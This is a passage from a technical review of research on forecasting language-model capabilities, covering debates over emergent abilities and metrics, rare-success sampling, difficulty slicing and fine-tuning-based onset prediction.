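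Even that choice becomes uncertain for much larger models. When the team let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves implied that normalizing afterwards would eventually do better, but only at sizes beyond any it had trained. When it assumed a shared irreducible loss, normalizing first did better at every size. The team could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

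### Using more than the average loss

Two studies from 2026 try to forecast scores on irregular tasks by giving the forecaster more information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network of 19.5 million parameters. They trained it on 144 DataDecide runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. It forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%.

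Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. For comparison, the team fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each task to predict its score from average loss. These curves were off by 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss rather than a forecast. The test runs included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. The logistic curves' error on these unfamiliar models was about four times their error on new runs of familiar ones.

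The team also trained versions of the network with less information. The table gives the average miss in points for five of the tasks.

| Task | Always guessing the task's average score | Logistic curve, true loss | Network, early scores only | Network, early scores and average loss | Network, early scores and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
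| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

On MMLU, the logistic curve was barely more accurate than always guessing the average score from the training runs. BoolQ scores were hard to predict with every method.

Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement over logistic curves to the flexible network and the early scores, and about 10% to the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the early scores gave no overall benefit. The 10% supports their argument that averaging discards useful information. But most of the gain comes from using the model's own early scores, which a single logistic curve for all models can't do. If those scores are all at chance, that advantage is limited to what the network has learned from other models on similar tasks.

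Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used text closer to the task. They took worked solutions written by strong AI models and measured a weaker model's next-token predictions on them. One metric is how often the solution's next token is among the weaker model's five most probable. Others use the model's uncertainty or give more weight to rare tokens. None of the 80 proxy metrics requires the model being tested to solve a problem itself.

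One study ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard tests, which covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming contests and professional knowledge. A combination of proxy metrics, tuned on four of the tests and tried on the other two, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. The gap is less surprising given that the models came from six families and had been through several kinds of training after pre-training, since both differences weaken the link between general loss and ability.

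To forecast scores rather than rank finished models, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, and ten easier tests. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Predictions from the proxy metrics were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute.

Forecasts from the proxy metrics were the most accurate on five of the ten tests, including MMLU, where they were off by 0.1 points and forecasts from loss were off by 3.6. On ARC-Easy, the proxy forecasts were off by 4.9 points and the loss forecasts by only 0.1. On OpenBookQA, the proxy forecasts were off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. With one model and one final checkpoint per test, some of the very small errors are probably luck. On the hard tests, the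 team extrapolated the proxy metrics during pre-training but not the accuracy, so it is still unknown whether the method can forecast scores where small models fail at nearly everything.

### What the 39% depends on

The share of predictable tasks depends first on which tasks people test. One research team chose the 46 tasks rather than sampling them at random, and several come from the same collections, so they partly repeat each other. If they were a random sample of some larger population, sampling uncertainty alone would put the share anywhere from about 25% to 53%. A list with more reading-comprehension tests would probably have given a higher share, and one with more competition mathematics a lower one, since models of this size would have failed nearly all of the mathematics.

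Whether a task seems to follow a simple curve also depends on the range of models tested. Du and colleagues' MMLU scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Researchers would find no trend on MMLU if all their models had losses above 2.2, could find a predictable trend if all had losses below it, and would see something like a breakthrough only if they had models on both sides. Krajewski and colleagues got good fits on 12 benchmarks after removing every run near chance, so their results are compatible with a survey in which most tasks are irregular.

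The share of tasks classed as predictable also depends on judgement, because the line between "predictable" and "noisy" depends on how much scatter one tolerates. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify particular tasks differently, and say the same would be true of formal criteria. A stricter reader who moved five tasks out of the predictable class would get a share of 28%, and a more lenient one who moved five in would get 50%.

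These figures don't measure how likely a new ability is to surprise forecasters. The other 61% includes tasks on which the score rises steadily but with a lot of scatter, and a forecaster would get the direction right on those. Only the breakthrough class resembles a sudden onset. Some tasks in the trendless class may also turn out to have sudden onsets, because a flat line looks the same whether the ability is about to appear or never will.

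Forecasts for tasks in the predictable class can still be far off. Lourie and colleagues could see the scores of all the models when they judged a curve, while a forecaster sees only those of the small ones. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and RedPajama shared a curve, yet Gadre and colleagues' forecasts of their largest models' error rates were off by 80% and 26%. The survey also covers only abilities that already had tests, which tend to be ones people expected models to gain. There is no reason to think that unexpected abilities would divide into the six classes in the same proportions.

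## Does a sudden onset survive a change of metric?

Most reported onsets come from tests that mark each answer right or wrong. A model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right scores nothing, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. If the test gave partial credit, a developer might see steady progress in small models and have no sudden onset to predict.

### How gradual improvement can look sudden

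Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument with a short calculation. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each token (p) | Loss per answer token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match score (p¹⁰) |
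|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The exact-match score gains 3 points while p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and 55 points while it rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each answer token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. It equals (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. Since p is e^(−loss), the score on an answer of n tokens is

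accuracy = e^(−n × (N/c)^α)

This formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of N. The curve has no threshold, and it starts to rise at a larger N when the answer is longer. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a formula of the same form to benchmark scores, with compute in place of N.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. When p is 0.5, the model gets one answer in 1,024 right, so it has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test.

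The calculation treats errors as independent, although Schaeffer and colleagues accept that they aren't. It depends much more on the assumption that p rises smoothly on the task. A smooth average loss doesn't rule out a sudden drop in a model's loss on the answers to sums, and if that happened, partial credit would not remove the jump.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to models that always output their most probable token. Their accuracy depends only on whether the correct token ranks first, not on how probable it is. The paper's scaling law describes how often the correct token ranks among the top k, and multiplying this frequency across the tokens of an answer again gives an S-shaped curve. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent.

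### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models grew. The improvement looked gradual when the team scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the calculation predicts.

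Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the plot with more test problems has a logarithmic accuracy axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks mild. Four models are too few to show whether a curve is smooth, since the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest.

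A model can also improve its edit distance without learning any arithmetic, by learning to answer with a number of the right length. If each digit is a token and the correct answer has four digits, a reply of four random digits needs at most about 3.6 edits on average, while a long sentence needs many more.

On BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that a real jump should appear under any reasonable metric. They used an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's scores by the median step from one size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics had high values. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. (This percentage would mean less if most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway.)

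Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off for a high emergence score was 100, which they consider too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10 points, which gives an emergence score of only 8.5.

The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were public, so the team could score them again. They rescored four tasks on which multiple-choice accuracy had seemed to jump, this time with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The jumps disappeared, although Berti and colleagues note that one of the four tasks had shown no jump in accuracy.

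Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that labeled handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was labeled correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created the ones in GPT-3 or PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported cases appear to be mirages.

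### Progress towards guessing

Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric explained the sudden onset on MMLU and C-Eval, where their models had stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2. They replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. This probability also stayed at chance until about the same loss, and then rose.

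The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this does not necessarily show hidden progress. The score for each question is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Suppose a model ignores the questions and always gives option A a probability of 100%. When A is correct, which happens on a quarter of the questions, the score is 0. Otherwise the model is off by 1 on both A and the correct option, so the score is 2, and the average over all questions is 1.5.

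A model that puts 100% on a random one of the four options has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Switching from the first habit to the second halves the score, but neither requires any ability to answer the questions. Du and colleagues therefore do not count an improvement towards 0.75 as evidence of ability. Their models did not get below 0.75 until they reached the pre-training loss threshold.

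However, a Brier score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model is guessing, because a model that is always fully confident and right half the time scores 1.0. In Du and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance, which rules out this possibility.

Du and colleagues also reinterpret the LaMDA result. They suspect that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on one task otherwise looks too low. Uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability, would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 with four options and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If they are right, the smooth improvement in the smaller models was progress towards uniform guessing.

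Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to judging multiple-choice tasks by the perplexity of the correct options alone. That perplexity improved smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks in the OPT models, but the incorrect options were becoming more probable too, so they argue that a useful metric has to compare correct and incorrect options.

### Answering with a letter

Changing how a test presents its questions can matter more than changing the metric. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the random seed. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, were on the team. They tested the models on MMLU in the same two formats that Bhagia and colleagues used. In the standard format, the model answers with a letter. In the "cloze" format, it ranks the options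 by the probability of their full text.

The table gives the average accuracy at the end of training and the rank correlation between training time and each of two metrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric improved at every checkpoint.

| Format | Final accuracy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 25.9% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
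| Full text (cloze) | 37.5% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In the letter format, the continuous metric showed barely more of a trend than accuracy did. In the cloze format, the same models improved steadily on the same questions under both metrics. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its performance in the letter format jumped at around 800 billion tokens under both accuracy and a continuous metric, and from then on it did better with letters than with full text.

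At least part of the sudden rise on MMLU can therefore come from learning to answer with a letter, as it seemed to in the OLMo 2 models. Huang and colleagues found that MMLU scores tracked compression much less closely in the letter format. The scores of the Yi and Qwen models changed by nearly 20 points on average between formats. Huang and colleagues also cite work in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised MMLU scores but didn't help on tasks in other formats. So a developer might be able to move the onset on MMLU by changing a small part of the training data, with little effect on the average loss.

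The letter format probably doesn't fully explain Du and colleagues' threshold. They presented RACE in a similar way to MMLU, yet their models improved on it from the start, and GSM8K is not a multiple-choice test. But they did not report MMLU results in a cloze format, so the models may have had some of the knowledge needed for MMLU before reaching the threshold.

Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous metrics because they are less noisy. On ARC-Challenge, the signal-to-noise ratio was 46 for accuracy and 382 for a continuous metric. However, they divide the average score by its spread across seeds, so the points that guessing would earn count as signal. Even on letter-format MMLU, where the models were close to guessing, the ratio rises from 52 for accuracy to 348 for the continuous metric. If the signal is instead the distance from chance, the ratios for accuracy and the continuous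 metric are about 17 and 26 on ARC-Challenge, and 1.8 and 1.6 on MMLU. Continuous metrics may still help to compare models that have begun to improve, but these figures don't show that such metrics detect an ability earlier.

### From the probability of an answer to accuracy

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the step at which multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. A test program starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative of its loss. The program converts this to a probability and divides that by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. The model's choice is the option with the largest share, and accuracy measures whether it is correct.

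An invented question with four options shows how the steps can diverge. Option A is correct, and the four models are listed from smallest to largest.

| Probability of A, B, C and D | Loss on A (nats) | A's share of the four | Brier score | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 5.30 | 25% | 0.85 | B, wrong |
| 2%, 5%, 0.6%, 0.4% | 3.91 | 25% | 0.96 | B, wrong |
| 10%, 12%, 2%, 1% | 2.30 | 40% | 0.60 | B, wrong |
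| 30%, 15%, 3%, 2% | 1.20 | 60% | 0.26 | A, right |

The correct answer, A, becomes 20 times more probable over the first three models, yet all three answer wrongly because B remains more probable. A's share is also a continuous metric, but between the first two models it doesn't change, and the Brier score gets worse. The loss on A falls throughout, so a plot of it would show steady progress, while a plot of A's share would start flat and then rise.

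Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using 12 benchmarks and five families of open models. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the probability assigned to all the answer options. The Brier score was about as hard to predict as this share, and accuracy was even harder. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

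Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either is a close rival to the correct answer, so the shifts may not cancel out. The team found that correct and incorrect options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate scaling curve to each wrong option on each question. Bhagia and colleagues had a related difficulty forecasting a loss that included the wrong options.

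### Three claims about smoothness

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the critics that exact match is often what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let people predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth metric did.

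The dispute mixes three separate claims: that progress is smooth under some metric, that someone could have chosen that metric in advance to predict the onset, and that the useful ability arrives gradually. The table shows how far each study supports each claim.

| Study | Smooth under some metric | Metric could have been chosen in advance | Useful ability arrives gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023 | Yes for GPT-3's arithmetic, disputed for LaMDA | Not tested | Not for long exact answers |
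| Du and colleagues | Not on MMLU or C-Eval, once compared with chance | No, none of their metrics gave a warning | Only after the threshold |
| Madaan and colleagues | Yes for MMLU in the cloze format | Not tested for the time of the jump | No for MMLU with letters |
| Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly, for the log-probability of the correct answer | No, the wrong options matter too | Not tested |
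| Wei | On some tasks but not all | No evidence found | No |

Some abrupt changes remain even under a continuous metric. Wei points to a task of writing English in phonetic symbols, where the loss on the correct answers has a large kink. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from a mixture of biographies and web text, and their validation loss had sharp transitions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), repeated training runs still fell into separate groups under a continuous metric.

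French-to-English translation is a weaker exception. Berti and colleagues count it because scores jumped under BLEU, which gives partial credit for matching sequences of words. But Schaeffer and colleagues explain that BLEU is also a harsh metric. It takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so if any rate is zero, the whole score is zero. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

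A change of metric helps with forecasting only if someone could have chosen the metric in advance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the mirage argument as mainly about predictability. On that reading, if people call an ability emergent because they could not predict it, a metric that makes it predictable removes their reason for doing so. But Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models whose results were already known, and did not use the three smaller GPT-3 models to forecast the accuracy of the largest. Since Wei's reply, other teams have forecast accuracy from a loss that changes smoothly, sometimes to within a percentage point or two, but mostly with small models that were already above chance.

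Whether a model becomes useful gradually depends on what people use it for. People can still use a translation with one wrong word in ten, so partial credit measures real value in translation. But an account number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model becomes useful for copying account numbers only when p is close to 1. The steep rise in exact-match scores on this task therefore reflects a steep rise in usefulness, even if nothing inside the model changed suddenly.

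To tell whether an ability appeared suddenly, researchers need to check more than the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating questions by difficulty, changing the prompts, removing the worked examples and looking for internal measures that change before the score does. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in the literature even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and that it is unclear which of the others reflect a change in how the model works.

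## Attempts to foresee an onset from models below it

Forecasting an onset from models that still score at chance requires a measurement that changes before the score does. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models' losses on HellaSwag and COPA closely tracked those of large models, even though the small models answered no better than by guessing. But this correlation is not enough to predict when the score will rise. Researchers have tried three main ways to predict that: counting very rare successes, separating easy questions from hard ones, and fine-tuning the small models on the task.

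### Counting rare successes

Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 10,000 attempts. If a tester samples 100 answers, there is a 99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰) that all of them are wrong and the model scores zero. A model that succeeds ten times as often, once in 1,000 attempts, will still score zero about 90% of the time, so 100 samples are usually too few to show the improvement.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by sampling many more answers. Their method, PassUntil, checks each answer as the model produces it and stops after r correct answers, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They capped K at 100,000 on most tests and 10,000 on HumanEval, so a pass rate far below 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000 on HumanEval, still comes out as zero.

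The estimate for a single question is rough. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and r is 1, the first success has about a 90% chance of coming between attempts 500 and 30,000. The estimate r/K is also too high on average, about double the true rate when r is 2. Averaging over many questions reduces the scatter but not the bias.

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the pass rate depends on the number of parameters N as

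pass rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

which has the same form as the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact-match scores. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln(pass rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

They trained seven models on code, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and then another seven on a mixture of code and text. In each series, they fitted the line to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the pass rate of the largest.

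Their simpler method fit one line to the average pass rate on the whole test. The other fit a separate curve to each question, because an easy question may be nearly solved at a model size where a hard one has barely begun to improve. On some hard questions, the small models gave too few correct answers to fit a curve. For those, the team forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate using the relationship between the two on easier questions.

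| Test and training data | Actual pass rate, 2.4B model | Forecast from one line | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

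The paper's abstract highlights the error of 0.05%, the lowest of the eight. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emojis, the more elaborate method did worse than the simple one. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit.

None of these forecasts predicted an onset. On HumanEval, the model with 1.5 billion parameters already solved one of the easier problems in 80% of its attempts, so an ordinary test would have shown progress. On the other two tests, even the target model was still below the visible onset. Emoji Movie had 41 questions, so a model with a pass rate of 0.26% and one attempt at each would answer 0.1 of them correctly on average. Hu and colleagues did show that a score that looks like zero can be growing steadily, and that they could predict its next value to within about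 20%.

The method also requires that lucky guesses be much rarer than real successes. In nine of the original 50 Emoji Movie questions, the title was a common word such as "it", which small models produced by accident about as often as large ones. Hu and colleagues removed those questions, along with three date questions that required no reasoning about dates. Guessing alone gives a pass rate of 25% on a four-option test, which hides any small improvement, and they say the method doesn't currently work on such tests, which include MMLU in its usual form.

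### Abilities that speed up

Hu and colleagues also tried PassUntil on eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must learn an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the points curved away from a straight line as the ability grew faster and faster relative to the usual law, a pattern the team calls "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge.

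Long chains of reasoning can't explain this bend, at least under the team's assumptions. They proved that if the success rate on each step follows the usual law, the rate for the whole chain bends the other way or stays straight, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it.

They suggest that a model may contain more than one way of doing a task. In an invented example, method A has a pass rate of e^(−8 × N^(−0.2)) and method B has a pass rate of e^(−40/N), where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1 billion parameters, A works once in about 3,000 attempts and B practically never does. At 100 billion, A works 4% of the time and B works 67% of the time. A forecaster with models of up to 1 billion parameters would see only A, fit it perfectly, and forecast a 4% pass rate at 100 billion.

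A curve that combines two such methods fit the five tasks better than the usual law. That is not surprising, because the curve has four constants instead of two, there were at most seven models, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues say they fitted these tasks but didn't predict them. If they are right about the cause, counting rare successes can miss the most important kind of onset, because the method that will eventually dominate is almost undetectable in the small models.

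### Separating easy questions from hard ones

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, but Wu and Lo proposed a method in 2024 that does. They grouped each test's questions by difficulty and found that an average score that stays flat can hide two curves moving in opposite directions. On hard questions, performance falls with scale and then recovers, the U-shaped scaling described earlier. On easy questions, it rises, falls, and then keeps rising. The invented scores below show how the two curves can cancel out on a four-option test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

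| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Second | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Third | 31% | 19% | 25% |
| Largest | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The last column alone shows three models scoring at chance and then a jump. Wu and Lo place the onset where performance on the easy questions stops falling and starts rising.

Wu and Lo's forecasting procedure, Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts a test's questions by difficulty and fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using a continuous score and only models below the onset. It then extends both curves to larger models and combines them into a forecast for the whole test, which lies between the two. Wu and Lo reported that the procedure predicted the rise on tests including MMLU. They tested it on public models whose scores were already available.

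The method depends on extrapolating curves that change direction, which is risky. In the invented example, the first three models' results give only one hint that scores on the easy questions will improve, and a forecaster who fitted a simple hump to 30%, 35% and 31% would predict further decline. Sorting the questions by difficulty is also hard. If every available model is close to guessing, some questions will look easy only because the models happened to get them right, and the next model will tend to do worse on them for that reason alone. Sorting the questions with larger models would avoid this problem, but a real forecaster doesn't have them yet.

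### Fine-tuning moves the onset

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They asked whether someone with access only to models that perform at chance could predict the pre-training loss at which a few-shot score (the score with a handful of worked examples in the prompt) would begin to rise. Their method relies on the observation that when they first fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, the rise began at a higher loss, in weaker models. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the higher the loss at which it began.

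They used OpenLLaMA, open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Four tests were suitable because the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance throughout its training, while the two larger models came to score above chance: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model.
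2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the full task data, then separately on a half, a quarter and so on, down to a few hundred examples or so.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which the score starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to the way this loss changes with the amount of data, and extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

For the third step, they model the score as flat and then rising in a straight line:

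score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pre-training loss, E is the loss at the onset, A is the slope after it and B is the score before it. This is Du and colleagues' definition of a loss threshold with a straight line for the rising part. For the fourth step, they use what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. With invented values of 0.005, 2 and 1.8, the onset comes at a loss of 2.22 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 2.04 after 1,000. Setting D to 5, for a prompt with five worked examples, gives 1.81, which is the forecast. In practice the team fits both formulas at once and gives more weight to the runs with little data, since those are closest to the case they want to predict.

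Treating a prompt with five examples as if it were fine-tuning on five examples is a simplification, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. It seems to do little harm, since the forecasts barely changed when the team used one or ten instead of five.

| Test | Forecast onset (nats) | Actual onset (nats) | Error (nats) | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
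| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

The first three columns of numbers come from forecasts that used every checkpoint of the small model. For the last column, the team removed the latest checkpoints one at a time and repeated the forecast. They then compared the compute used to train the latest remaining checkpoint with that of the first model past the onset.

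These results also support using loss as the measure of scale. On each test, the three model sizes began to improve at about the same loss as one another, both before and after fine-tuning. That may not hold across architectures, since Tay and colleagues found that designs with equal loss performed very differently after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues still saw an onset on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, as Du and colleagues had on MMLU.

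### How fragile the forecasts are

Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it falls within 0.1 nats of the actual onset, which is a generous margin in terms of compute. With the printed Chinchilla exponents and a threshold 0.5 nats above the irreducible loss, placing the onset 0.1 nats too high underestimates the compute by a factor of about 3, and placing it 0.1 nats too low overestimates it by a factor of about 4. The permitted error is then roughly as large as the distance being forecast. The errors with all the checkpoints were at most 0.064 nats.

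The 90% intervals were too narrow to include the actual onset on two of the four tests. For MMLU, the interval ran from 1.825 to 1.869, and the onset was 1.814. For CoLA, it ran from 1.712 to 1.804, and the onset was 1.833. Intervals calculated a second way missed the onset on the same two tests.

The forecasts can also fail badly when some data is missing. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, which makes the forecast useless. The team fine-tuned on two random samples of examples at each data size, and on the same test the error was 0.035 with one set of samples and 1.557 with the other. On GSM8K, the forecast narrowly failed with three checkpoints removed, with an error of 0.110 nats, but succeeded again with four removed. The distance of 3.9 times comes from that last success. Stopping before the failure would cut it to about 1.3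 times, because the small model used three times as much compute to reach the later checkpoint.

On GSM8K, three of the small model's checkpoints had already passed the onset, judging by the larger models, though they scored under 3%. Always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%, so a forecaster without the larger models would have taken the checkpoints to be at chance. The forecast still worked when these three checkpoints were left out.

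Some of the error may come from chance differences between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that some small Pythia models never learned a repetition task that others of the same size did. Each OpenLLaMA size was trained only once, so the forecast could be right about a typical run but wrong about that one.

The choice of tests is a bigger limitation. The larger models improved on all four, so the study can't show how often the method would forecast an onset that never comes. The team also compared formulas for the emergence law on the same four tests, and the plain power law did worse than the formula they chose. The published accuracy therefore partly reflects how well that formula suits these tests.

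### Two uses of the method

Snell and colleagues tried their method on choosing between two training corpora. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of web text and code from the first. Its MMLU score began to rise at a C4 loss of 2.318 nats, compared with 2.226 for the first version. The forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter models were 2.311 for the second version and 2.254 for the first, which put them in the right order. The two versions also have different tokenizers, which makes their losses per token hard to compare, so it isn't certain that the second version's data was better.

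The team also made a real forecast, for a set of programming problems called APPS that is much harder than HumanEval. Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three, the team estimated that the few-shot score would begin to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's. Using a scaling law fitted to the Llama 2 losses, they calculated that a model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion.

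That would be about 4.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Nobody can check the forecast without training such a model on Meta's private data. If a model trained differently succeeded on APPS, that wouldn't show whether the forecast was right, because different data can move the threshold.

It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the onset. Snell and colleagues found that very restricted fine-tuning, which makes only a simple change to each of the model's parameter matrices, moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did. Adding more worked examples to the prompt, or training a short artificial prefix for it, had almost no effect. Changing the parameters therefore seems to matter, but fine-tuning could be speeding up the learning of a new ability or bringing out one the model already had.

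A related finding supports the idea that exposure to the task matters a great deal. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt report in *Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that emergent behaviour largely vanishes once they adjust for how much models have trained on the test task, including in cases that the choice of metric can't explain. If so, a forecaster who doesn't know how much task-like text the next model will see is missing one of the main factors that determine when the ability appears.

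### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The later studies mostly use parts of these methods, and none repeats Snell and colleagues' full procedure on new models. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) come closest to a comparison in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. They tried to use a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the reasoning scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. The small model's accuracy was not a useful predictor. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it gradually fell during training while the large models' accuracy improved.

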